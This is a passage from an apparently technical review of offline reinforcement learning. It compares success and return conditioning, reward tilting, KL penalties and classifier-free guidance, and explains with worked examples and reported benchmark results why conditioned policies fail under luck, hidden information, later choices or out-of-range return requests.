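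Three quantities are therefore equal at every state: the relative improvement (the average advantage of π₊'s actions divided by V), the χ² distance between π₊ and π₀, and the action-influence. In the 90% and 10% case, success rises from 0.5 to 0.82, a relative improvement of 0.64. The two action probabilities change by factors of 1.8 and 0.2, so the χ² distance is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × (−0.8)² = 0.64. The success rates have a standard deviation of 0.4 around a mean of 0.5, so the action-influence is (0.4/0.5)² = 0.64.

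In Russo's example, conditioning on success barely improves the policy. Two equally common actions succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. The conditioned policy picks the better one 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. A reward maximizer would always pick the better action and succeed at a rate of 0.505, so conditioning achieves only 1% of the possible gain. More data would not help, because this calculation already assumes that the success rates are known exactly.

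This failure is easy to detect by comparing the old and new policies on the successful trajectories already in the log, without running either policy again. Little change between them means little improvement. However, the limit on how far conditioning changes the policy doesn't depend on whether a larger change would be safe or useful. If a behaviour policy always takes the same action in a state, it has zero action-influence, and conditioning leaves it unchanged there, however bad the action is.

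### Why rare actions stay rare

The χ² divergence divides by the old probability, so moving probability onto a rare action costs a great deal. Many reinforcement learning methods measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a | s) · log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) )

Russo illustrates the difference with three actions that π₀ takes 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. A policy that always takes one of the common actions has a χ² divergence of 1.04 from π₀ and a KL divergence of 0.71. For a policy that always takes the rare action, the χ² divergence is 49 but the KL divergence is only 3.9. Both divergences stay small when a policy drops a common action, but the trust-region method TRPO uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which prevents a policy from dropping any action altogether.

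Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action with small probability δ, and a new policy must stay within a fixed distance of it. Russo proves that the highest probability the new policy can give the action scales as √δ if the distance is χ² and as 1/log(1/δ) if it is KL. For an action taken once in a million times and a distance limit of 1, the maximum is about 0.1% under χ² and close to 10% under KL.

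Conditioning can be stricter than either bound, because its limit depends on the log and shrinks when the only good action is rare. If the average success rate is one half, an action with probability one in a million can rise to at most two in a million, even if it always succeeds. An action that π₀ never takes keeps probability zero.

### What the guarantee assumes

Russo's result applies to exact conditioning, but a trained network only approximates π₊. Its success rate can differ from that of π₊ by up to √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the network's excess prediction loss and M depends on how the states in successful logged runs differ from the states π₊ reaches. When actions fully determine what happens next, as when a language model adds words to a text, M is 1, so a network with an excess loss of 0.02 has a success rate within 10 percentage points of π₊'s. M can be larger when the environment is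 random. The rest of the theory leaves out the effects of limited data and imperfect networks.

The success label must also match what the user wants to maximize. For returns between 0 and 1, Russo labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its return, so the success rate equals the expected return. The guarantee then covers returns too, but adding a constant to every return changes the result. If two equally common actions have returns of 0.1 and 0.2, conditioning on success gives them odds of one to two. Adding 0.7 to both returns brings the odds close to even, although it wouldn't change a maximizer's choice.

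Finally, the comparison is with one fixed behaviour policy. When several people or programs produced the log, that policy is their average, and a planner can beat the average while doing worse than some of them. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) had derived the same reweighting by Q and pointed out this problem. Suppose half of a log comes from someone heading for goal A, who always goes left, and half from someone heading for goal B, who always goes right. Going left reaches A 60% of the time, and going right reaches it 40% of the time. A policy conditioned on reaching A goes left with probability 0.6 and reaches A 52% of the time. This is better than the log's 50% average but worse than the 60% achieved by the person heading for A. In the paper's two-task example, the same effect lowers returns by about 13%.

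### Reward tilting and the KL penalty

Success conditioning has no setting for how strongly to favour good actions. Reward tilting does:

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp( A(s, a) / β )

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and β is a temperature. A smaller β shifts more probability to high-advantage actions. In the 90% and 10% case, the better action has a probability of 69% when β is 1, 90% when β is 0.36 and 99.97% when β is 0.1.

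Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the same formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, examine the version used to fine-tune language models on human preferences, which maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a whole text, r(x) is its reward, and π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. The best policy is

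π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole trajectories. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives r = β (log π* − log π₀ + log Z). Putting this into J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. Maximizing reward under a KL penalty therefore means matching the tilted distribution.

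Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They prefer to describe penalized fine-tuning as Bayesian inference, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. One of their reasons is that reward maximization without the penalty degrades language models, while methods that match a target distribution without maximizing reward work well. But a fully trained model behaves the same under either description, because both give the same π*. The penalty may also matter less in practice than in the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given KL distance.

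*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews control as inference, an approach that derives reward maximization from conditioning. It uses the same kind of "optimal" label as Diffuser, but one for each time step. Conditioning on all the labels again weights each trajectory by the exponential of its total reward. In Levine's basic version, all actions are equally likely before conditioning. When actions fully determine what happens next, the conditioned policy maximizes expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Dividing the rewards by a temperature and lowering it towards zero recovers ordinary reward maximization. In a random environment, exact conditioning would also treat lucky outcomes as more likely than they are, so Levine holds the environment's probabilities fixed and adjusts only the policy.

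Success conditioning is a form of tilting, because multiplying by the success probability Q is the same as multiplying by exp(log Q). At each state, it maximizes expected reward under a KL penalty, where β is 1 and the reward is log Q. The logarithm explains why conditioning barely favors one action over another when both succeed often. Raising the success probability from 1% to 2% adds 0.69 to log Q, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.02.

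If β is small, ordinary tilting can move a policy much further from the data than conditioning does. When a one-in-a-million action always succeeds and every other action in that state succeeds half the time, as in the earlier example, conditioning raises the action's probability to two in a million, while tilting with β = 0.02 raises it above 99.99%. A KL penalty keeps a policy close to the data only if the penalty is large compared with the differences in reward.

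### Exact returns, thresholds and tilts

When returns take many values, a designer can define success in several ways. A Decision Transformer conditions on one return r. The Bayes formula still holds, with P(return = r | s, a) in place of Q and P(return = r | s) in place of V, so an action that would yield more than r loses probability just like one that would yield less. A threshold counts every return above it as a success, however far above. Tilting excludes no returns and gives extra weight to every additional point of return.

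The table compares them in a single state with three actions, A, B and C, which always return 2, 6 and 9 respectively. The behaviour policy takes A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%.

| Rule | A (return 2) | B (return 6) | C (return 9) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 70% | 25% | 5% | 3.4 |
| Success with probability return/10 | 42% | 45% | 13% | 4.7 |
| Return of at least 6 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 6.5 |
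| Return of exactly 6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Return of exactly 9 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.0 |
| Tilting by exp(return/β), β = 2 | 17% | 44% | 39% | 6.5 |
| Tilting by exp(return/β), β = 1 | 1% | 20% | 79% | 8.3 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.0 |

Requesting a return of exactly 9 produces the same behaviour as maximization. That return occurs in only 5% of the log, so the ceiling of 1/V allows a twentyfold increase, just enough to raise the probability of C from 5% to 100%. How cautious a conditioned policy is therefore depends on the return requested. When actions determine the outcome, requesting the best return in the log leaves only the best logged action.

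The threshold keeps B and C in their original ratio of five to one, but it still does better than the faithful success label. Russo shows that, at any state, the threshold's improvement divided by the faithful label's equals the square root of the ratio of their action-influences, times the correlation between the advantages they assign. In the table, the threshold raises action-influence from 0.41 to 2.33 with a correlation of 0.96, so its improvement is 2.3 times as large. The correlation can fall, even below zero, when returns depend partly on chance and a high threshold favours actions with volatile returns.

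Lee and colleagues' Atari model combines tilting with exact requests by sampling a return from a tilted distribution and then conditioning on it. With perfect predictions, this gives the same probabilities as tilting whole trajectories. Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments*, instead request the single return g that maximizes P(g | o) · exp(αg), where o is the current observation and α corresponds to 1/β. In the table's example, a planner using this rule requests 6 and always takes B when α is 0.5, but requests 9 and always takes C when α is 1. Like Lee and colleagues' method, this rule removes the need for the user to choose a target for each game, in this case 33 text adventures.

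### Guidance as a dial

Classifier-free guidance provides an adjustable version of success conditioning. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, begin with policies of the form

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · f( A(s, a) )

where f is bounded, never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. They prove that any such policy is at least as good as π₀. Success conditioning uses f = A + V, which is just Q, and reward tilting uses f = exp(A/β). Raising f to a power w ≥ 0 preserves the guarantee, and for reaching a goal the result is

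π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a)^w

The exponent w is the guidance weight, and w = 1 is ordinary success conditioning. In the 90% and 10% case, the better action has a probability of 90% at w = 1, 98.8% at w = 2 and 99.9% at w = 3. In Russo's near-tie, the better action has a probability of only 51.5% at w = 3, and reaching 99% would require a weight of about 230.

As w grows, the policy approaches always choosing the action with the highest Q among those π₀ sometimes takes. This Q is still calculated as if the behaviour policy will make every later decision. Guidance therefore performs one round of policy improvement, whereas a full reinforcement learner re-estimates Q for the new policy and improves that policy again.

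Frans and colleagues' method, CFGRL, applies Decision Diffuser's form of guidance to single actions instead of plans. A user can change w without retraining, whereas methods that build the exponential weighting into the training loss must be retrained for each β.

CFGRL, which learned no value function, had an average success rate of 22% with w fixed at 3 on 24 simulated goal-reaching tasks, including mazes, block moving and puzzles. The same type of network averaged 17% at w = 1. Success rose on 17 tasks and fell on 3, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. The largest gains were in a giant maze (4% to 30%) and a block-moving task with camera input (13% to 37%). When separate networks chose subgoals and actions, and guidance was applied to both, success at steering a humanoid robot through a medium-sized maze rose from 23% to 64%.

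In a second set of tests, an offline maximizer supplied a value function, and the network received a label for whether each action's advantage was at least zero. Frans and colleagues point out that w should make no difference here, because the label's f is either 0 or 1 and raising either to a power leaves it unchanged. Yet larger weights improved performance, so the formula does not fully explain what guidance does. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves that two standard diffusion samplers with guidance do not in general draw from the distribution that the exponent describes. *PrefPI* (2026), which uses guidance to steer robots towards preferred behaviour, calls the formula an idealization.

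Success in the goal-reaching tasks generally rose with the guidance weight w, but on some tasks it fell beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues suggest this was probably because the policy had moved too far from the data. With exact predictions, a larger w could only raise the average Q of the chosen action. But a trained network is reliable mainly near the actions it has seen, and a large w magnifies its errors along with the real differences between good and typical actions.

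*π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot-control model conditioned on whether an action has a high advantage. The paper warns that large guidance weights can push actions to the extremes of their range and make the robot behave aggressively. The model's designers adjusted the threshold for a "good" action instead of relying on strong guidance.

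## What goes wrong when success depends on luck, hidden information or later choices?

Conditioning on success favours the actions that came before success in the log, which works well if those actions caused the success. But a high return can also come from a lucky draw, from something the original player knew but the log didn't record, or from good decisions later in the run. A model can predict all of these correctly and still choose bad actions.

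### A lucky gamble

Suppose a log contains two actions in equal numbers. Gambling pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. The safe action always pays 5. If a user requests a return of 10, Bayes' rule gives

π(gamble | return = 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 100%

The safe action never returns 10, so the model always gambles and gets an average return of 1. A maximizer chooses the safe action because its average return is 5. The model has correctly learned that every return of 10 came from a gamble, but a policy that imitates successful actions "cannot re-create the luck", as Russo puts it, so the model's gambles will win no more often than any others.

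The outcome depends on how the user defines success. If the user requests a return of 5, the model always chooses the safe action. With Russo's faithful label, which here marks each run a success with probability return/10, the model chooses the safe action five times in six and averages 4.3, compared with 3 in the log. If the user requests 10, conditioning excludes the nine in ten gambles that returned nothing.

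*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested this on three tasks that involve chance. In the simplest, one action always gives a reward of 1, and one of the two gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The training data contains all three actions equally often. A model conditioned on a return of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time and the safe action otherwise, so its average return is (1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) = −0.17.

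Another task was Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. The agent can guarantee a win by playing well, or it can stack four pieces on the right and rely on the opponent failing to block them. Half of the log came from a near-perfect player and half from a player that only stacked on the right. The last task was a shortened version of the sliding-tile game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent earns a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile.

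The best possible average was 1 on every task. The Decision Transformer scored −0.02 at gambling and 0.57 at 2048, while CQL, the offline maximizer, scored 1.0 and 0.70. In Connect Four, CQL scored 0.61, but Paster and colleagues give conflicting figures for the Decision Transformer, 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24, which fits the lower figure better.

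Paster and colleagues increased the 2048 log from 5% of its 5 million steps to all of them, but the return-conditioned agent did not improve. A larger model wouldn't help either, because the fault remains even when the predictions are exact.

Maximizers usually avoid this fault because Q-values are averages over possible outcomes. With few records, a maximizer can still overrate a gamble that happened to win, but more data corrects that. A maximizer that searches for high-scoring futures in a generative model is more prone to the fault. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence-Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues) points out that when the environment could respond in several ways, simple beam search, which the Trajectory Transformer uses, keeps the best outcome as if the agent could choose it.

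### When a requested return does lead to the best policy

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a guarantee for a perfect model with unlimited data. It has three conditions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, the requested return occurs in the log with probability at least α.
- **Near-determinism.** At every step, the reward or next state differs from its usual value with probability at most ε.
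- **A consistent target.** The request falls by exactly the reward received, as in a Decision Transformer.

For a run of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

If nothing after the starting state is random (ε = 0) and the user requests the best return achievable from that state, the conditioned policy is optimal.

The 1/α term explains why a little randomness can hurt performance so much. If the requested return is about as rare as a lucky outcome, most of the records that match it may be lucky ones. In one of the paper's examples, with ε set to 0.01, one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while the other gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Requesting a return of 1 always selects the second action, which averages 0.01.

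Coverage can fail even in a deterministic task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one in which any request that favours the better opening matches fewer than one in 10^(H/2) logged runs, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is fewer than one in ten billion. More data would help in principle, but no one could collect enough.

Methods based on Q-values don't need a nearly deterministic environment or the right target return. They learn from individual steps and can work out the value of a sequence that never appears in full in the log. However, the log must cover the states and actions that a good policy would encounter, and the network must be able to represent the values involved. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that these methods are often unstable in practice.

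### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each trajectory with the average return of similar behaviour. One network sorts the trajectories into clusters, and its training loss favours clusters that help predict the agent's actions. A second network predicts the environment's next state from the history and the cluster, and the first network's loss rises when that prediction is good. This penalises clusters that separate lucky runs from unlucky ones. ESPER then estimates the average return of each cluster and trains a policy to predict actions from the state and this average.

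In the gamble from the beginning of this section, ESPER would put winning and losing bets in one cluster, with an average of 1, and the safe runs in another, with an average of 5. The highest value a user could then request from the log would be 5, which selects the safe action. ESPER scored 1.0 on Paster and colleagues' gambling task, 0.99 at Connect Four and 0.81 at 2048. In a deterministic environment every trajectory can have its own cluster, which makes the method equivalent to ordinary return conditioning, and on the standard locomotion datasets ESPER did about as well as the Decision Transformer. But it needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and it trains two networks against each other, which is sensitive to the settings.

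ESPER rests on a theorem about which goals a conditioned policy can achieve every time. With unlimited data and a perfect model, it can do so exactly when learning that a trajectory met goal z tells you nothing more about how the environment responded:

P(next state | history, z) = P(next state | history)

The history includes the latest action. In the gamble, the chance of winning is 10%, but it rises to 100% once we know the return was 10, so a return of 10 fails the test.

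The history matters here. The theorem's first version used only the current state and action, and *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample. An agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, in a deterministic environment. One cluster contains the sequences 00 and 11, and the other contains 01 and 10. A policy with no memory that imitates the first cluster picks 0 or 1 with equal probability both times, so half its runs belong to the second cluster. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require a policy with memory, though they report that memoryless ones work well in practice.

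Yang and colleagues' method replaces the requested return with a learned code z that summarizes the future of a trajectory. The policy learns to predict actions from the history and z. Given the history and action, z must have zero mutual information with each reward and next state, which means that knowing z does not help to predict them. The code can therefore carry information about what the agent will do, but not about chance outcomes in the environment. Yang and colleagues prove that, if training succeeds perfectly and the log reflects the real environment, the average return predicted for each code equals the return the policy achieves.

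On FrozenLake, a game in which the agent often slips sideways on ice, Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy when 70% of the logged actions were random, while the Decision Transformer did little better than plain behaviour cloning. Dichotomy of Control also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise, most clearly on harder ones such as the humanoid.

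Both remedies move conditioning closer to maximization. Dichotomy of Control samples many codes, estimates the average return of each and acts on the code with the highest estimate. ESPER does much the same when a user requests the highest average return among its clusters. Both methods choose only among kinds of behaviour found in the log, but they rank them by expected return, as a maximizer would.

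### Raising the bar too far

Russo uses a game with 100 slot-machine arms to show how raising a return threshold can help at first and then make results worse. One arm pays 0.9 on average, and its payoffs are rarely far from that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payoffs tend to fall near 0 or 1. The behaviour policy pulls all the arms equally often.

The figures below assume that each volatile arm's payoff follows a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, the midpoint of the range in Russo's example. The good arm's payoff follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution.

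| Definition of success | Good arm succeeds | Volatile arm succeeds | Chance of choosing the good arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equal to the payoff | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Payoff above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Payoff above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

The behaviour policy chooses the good arm 1% of the time. A threshold of 0.8 triples that rate, because the good arm's return usually exceeds the threshold and the volatile arms' returns usually don't. At 0.99, the good arm's return almost never exceeds the threshold, and the conditioned policy becomes worse than the behaviour policy. Raising the threshold therefore improves results at first and then makes them worse, and the training loss doesn't show when this reversal is about to happen.

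### What the trader knew

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall and always makes a profit. The log records the trades and profits but not what the trader knew.

A model trained on this log correctly predicts that the trader will buy half the time and sell the other half, and that a profit follows either way. If the model trades by sampling from these predictions, it buys or sells at random and loses money half the time. Yet after each of its own trades, it still predicts a guaranteed profit.

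Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a delusion and trace it to the difference between observing an action and intervening to set it. When the expert buys, the purchase is evidence that the stock will rise. When the model picks "buy" at random, the purchase carries no such evidence. In causal inference, do(buy) stands for a purchase that someone imposes regardless of what would normally lead to it. If rises and falls are equally likely,

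P(profit | buy) = 1

P(profit | do(buy)) = P(rise) × 1 + P(fall) × 0 = 1/2

A model trained to predict the log learns the first probability, but an agent that acts without the trader's knowledge needs the second.

Requesting a return can make the error worse. Suppose a correct trade gains 10, a wrong one loses 10, and the log also includes people who earned a sure 1 from a savings account. Requesting 10 makes the model trade every time, even though its own trades average 0. Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing a goal is an action by the user, and that conditioning on it produces false inferences about the hidden facts. Here, a return of 10 implies that the person trading knew which way the price would go.

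Over many steps, the model can also treat its own past actions as if an expert had chosen them. Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this with a slot-machine game with five arms, in which the best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The model imitates the expert but has no information about which arm is best.

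When the expert pulls arm 3, the model's odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's therefore doubles those odds after a loss. This model settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. In one of them, it pulled arm 3 in almost every round, although only 5 of its 20 pulls paid. When the program treated the model's pulls as interventions and learned only from the payoffs, the model ended all three runs mostly pulling the best arm.

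Language models can make the same mistake. In Douglas and colleagues' example, a model that can't identify who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author.

Neither more data nor a larger model solves the problem. Ortega and colleagues note that it would persist even if the log contained every possible sequence of actions and observations, because the log would still not show which hidden facts went with which sequence. It would help to record what the expert knew or to include observations rich enough to reveal it. Other remedies are to have an expert say what they would have done in the situations the model reaches, or to retrain the model on the results of its own actions.

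An online maximizer corrects the error by trading. About half its purchases lose money, so its estimate for buying falls to 0 and it chooses the savings account. An offline maximizer can't test purchases this way. Every purchase in its log gained 10, so its estimated Q-value for buying is 10, and it trades as recklessly as the conditioned model. Rawat notes that choices in observational data often correlate with unrecorded causes of the outcome, and that learning the effect of a new policy from a log requires extra assumptions about how people made those choices. When information is hidden, correcting the error therefore depends on whether the system can test its actions, not on whether it maximizes or conditions.

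### A good start that most players waste

Even if the log records everything the players knew, the value of an action can depend on who makes the later decisions. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Choosing a heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the player chooses next. Any other sequence loses.

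A diamond is the best first card for a player who will go on to choose two more. But suppose every player in the log chose at random. Only a quarter of those who started with a diamond won, compared with half of those who started with a heart. Conditioning on a win gives

π(diamond | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The conditioned agent therefore picks the worse first card two times in three. When it starts with a diamond, it always continues with diamonds, because every logged win from there did the same. It wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games. That is much better than the 3/8 for random play, but a perfect player would win every time.

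Douglas and colleagues' name for this is predictor-policy incoherence. The model predicts how the players in the log would finish the game, but the conditioned agent would finish it differently. They measure the mismatch by comparing a policy π with G(π), the policy obtained by conditioning π on reward:

κ(π) = Σ KL( G(π)(a | s) ‖ π(a | s) )

where the sum runs over states. It is zero when conditioning no longer changes the policy. For random play, conditioning contributes about 0.06 to the sum at the first card and 0.69 at each of the next two along the diamond route, where it turns an even choice into a certain one. The first card shows only a small mismatch because the model doesn't take the later improvements into account.

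Neither a larger model nor more games between random players would change the one-third, because the prediction is already correct. Better players would change it. For example, if one player in nine always chose diamonds and the rest played at random, diamonds and hearts would be equally common first cards among the winners.

Stronger guidance makes the agent play worse. Raising each action's success rate to the power w, as in CFGRL, lowers the chance of starting with a diamond from 1/3 at w = 1 to 1/5 at w = 2. The win rate falls from 67% to 60%, and it approaches 50% as w grows. Guidance strengthens the agent's preference for starting with a heart, because the players in the log did better after starting with one.

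A full maximizer avoids this fault by updating the value of early actions as later ones improve. Q-learning assigns a value of 1 to a third diamond, then to a second, and finally to a first, compared with 0.5 for a heart. A maximizer that estimates values only for the behaviour policy and then picks the highest-valued action always starts with a heart and wins half its games, doing worse than the conditioned agent.

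Policy-gradient methods have the same fault at the start of training. Russo proves that when the outcome is either success or failure, REINFORCE, the most basic of these methods, moves the policy in the same direction as a small step of success conditioning. Its first update from random play therefore favours hearts. But REINFORCE collects new games after every update, so the value of a diamond can rise as the agent learns to follow it with more diamonds.

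### Reckless or too cautious

These faults affect behaviour differently. Asking for a rare, lucky return makes an agent reckless, and so does asking for a return that only someone with hidden information could achieve. The three-card agent, by contrast, is too cautious and tends to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row, even though it could carry them out.

Luck can also make an agent too cautious when the better action is rare in the log. Suppose one arm wins 90% of the time but the players chose it for only 10% of their pulls, while the other arm wins 10% of the time and they chose it for the remaining 90%. Each arm then accounts for half of the logged wins, so a model conditioned on winning chooses between them evenly. It wins half the time, compared with 18% in the log and 90% for always pulling the better arm. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a version of this example, in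 which a win returns 1 and a loss returns 0, to show that sometimes no requested return gives a good policy. Yang and colleagues trained Dichotomy of Control on 1,000 pulls from such games, and it came close to the best possible score.

The same model can make both errors, depending on the return the user requests. In driving, Villaflor and colleagues associate high target returns with aggressive behaviour and low ones with cautious behaviour. Their planner considers several responses from the environment and chooses the behaviour with the best worst case. This protects against overly optimistic plans, but a strict worst-case planner would also choose a certain return of 1 over a 90% chance of 10.

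Some caution in a model may be useful for safety. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately train a powerful model on data that leaves it mistaken about what it can influence or which long plans it could carry out. Such a limit could be fragile, since the agent in the three-card game played the diamond route perfectly whenever it happened to start on it.

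## What happens when the requested return or the situation is outside the training data?

A trained network may have to act on inputs that its training log does not cover. A maximizer's policy usually takes only the state as input, but a return-conditioned model also takes the requested return, and either input can be unfamiliar. For example, a walking robot whose best logged run earned 4,000 points might be asked for 10,000 on the usual flat ground, or for 3,000 on a slope it has never walked on.

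### Requests above the best logged return

The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the requested return is too low, the agent may imitate mediocre trajectories, and if it is too high, the request may fall outside the dataset.

Chen and colleagues requested a wide range of returns from their Decision Transformer and compared them with the returns it achieved. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost exactly in Pong and on two of the robot tasks. In Seaquest, a submarine game, some requests were higher than the best return in the training data, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

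In its main Atari tests, the Decision Transformer was given a target return of about the best logged return in Breakout and Pong, and about five times the best logged return in Qbert and Seaquest. Its performance did not collapse under the fivefold requests, but it had little or no advantage over behaviour cloning with the same network and no return input. The Decision Transformer scored 15.4 in Qbert and 2.5 in Seaquest, while cloning scored 17.3 and 2.1. In Breakout and Pong, the Decision Transformer clearly beat cloning (267.5 to 138.9 and 106.1 to 85.2). Four games are too few to show that the size of the request caused this difference.

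### When performance collapses

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) got much worse results with the small RvS network of Emmons and colleagues when they always requested an expert's return, even if the log contained nothing close to it. On one log from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the network scored −0.4, about the same as random actions. After Nguyen and colleagues changed the training procedure, the same kind of network scored 40.4 with the same log and request, so the log contained enough information to run fairly well. Emmons and colleagues had avoided the collapse by tuning the request for each task, which requires trial runs that an offline learner is not supposed to need.

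Typically, the achieved return rises with the requested return until it nears the best return in the log, then drops steeply. Nguyen and colleagues traced the drop to two causes, one of which is the data. The drop was worst on logs recorded while an agent was still learning, because most of those trajectories have low returns and the network has few examples of how to act when a high return is requested.

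The other cause is the architecture. The Decision Transformer did not collapse on the same walking datasets. It receives the return and the state as separate tokens, so its attention layers can give little weight to an unfamiliar return and still predict a sensible action from the state. The RvS network mixes both inputs from its first layer. To test this explanation, Nguyen and colleagues merged the return and state tokens in a Decision Transformer. The modified version followed the requested return more closely, but it also broke down when that return was too high.

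Their remedy, ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC), has a part for each cause. The first part shows the network more high-return trajectories. It sorts trajectories into 20 bins by return and samples each bin with probability proportional to

f / (f + λ) · exp( −(R_best − R) / κ )

where f is the fraction of the log in that bin, R is the bin's average return, R_best is the best return in the log, and λ is 0.01. The scale κ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. A bin whose average lies κ below the best therefore gets a factor of 0.37, and one 3κ below gets 0.05. The factor f / (f + λ) keeps very rare returns from dominating. It equals 0.91 for a bin with 10% of the trajectories and 0.09 for a bin with 0.1%.

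The second part trains the network to handle excessive requests. It takes the top 5% of trajectories, adds a random amount to their returns-to-go so that the total is at least R_best, and penalizes the network if its action differs from the logged one. If the best logged return is 5,000, a run that earned 4,800 might be labeled 5,300, and the network learns to respond to a request for 5,300 by acting as the agent did in that run.

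Weighting alone improved results at high requests, but performance still fell quickly beyond the best logged return. Adding the penalty removed the drop. With both, scores over nine locomotion datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5 for RvS and from 66.7 to 71.9 for the CWBC version of the Decision Transformer, compared with 80.6 for the offline maximizer CQL. The best request for plain RvS was 80% of the best logged return on one walking dataset and 100% on two others, so capping requests at the best logged return would be simpler but would not always give the best results.

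When the requested return is impossible, CWBC makes a model produce roughly the best behaviour in its training data. This prevents the collapse but does not achieve the requested return.

### Do models follow the request at all?

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, measured how closely several models' returns match the return requested. They varied the requested return across each task's range, ran each model 30 times per request, and calculated the root-mean-square gap between requested and achieved scores. The Decision Transformer's average gap over nine locomotion datasets was 21.4 points on a scale where an expert scores 100. On HalfCheetah, changing the requested return barely affected most models' scores.

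Some of this gap comes from requests the data cannot support. One HalfCheetah log comes from a single half-trained policy, and the Decision Transformer usually scores 42.6 there. If requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that scored 42.6 whatever the request would have a gap of about 30. A model that met every request up to 42.6 and scored 42.6 on higher ones would still have a gap of about 25. The measured gap was 29.2, close to that of the model that doesn't respond to requests. Returns vary little in a log from one policy, so the network gains little from using the return input.

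Yang and Zhang's method, Q-Align DT, trains a Q-function alongside the transformer. During training, it raises or lowers the returns-to-go by a random amount and compares the transformer's actions before and after the change. It penalizes the transformer if a higher requested return leads to an action with a lower Q-value, or a lower requested return leads to an action with a higher one. The ordinary imitation loss keeps the actions close to those in the training data.

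On the same HalfCheetah log, Q-Align DT reached 65.3 when asked for a high return, and its gap was 12.4. A model that matched every requested return up to 65.3, and scored 65.3 on any higher request, would have a gap of about 12, so Q-Align DT appears to nearly match the requested returns that it is able to reach.

The table gives averages over the nine datasets. QT and QCS are transformers that use a Q-function to favor higher-value actions, and DC replaces the transformer's attention with a simpler operation.

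| Model | Score when asked for a high return | Gap between request and result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| DC | 82.2 | 17.9 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-Align DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS score well, but the returns they achieve match the requested returns less closely than the plain Decision Transformer's do, because the push towards high values applies whatever return the user requests. A user who requests a mediocre return is therefore likely to get a high one.

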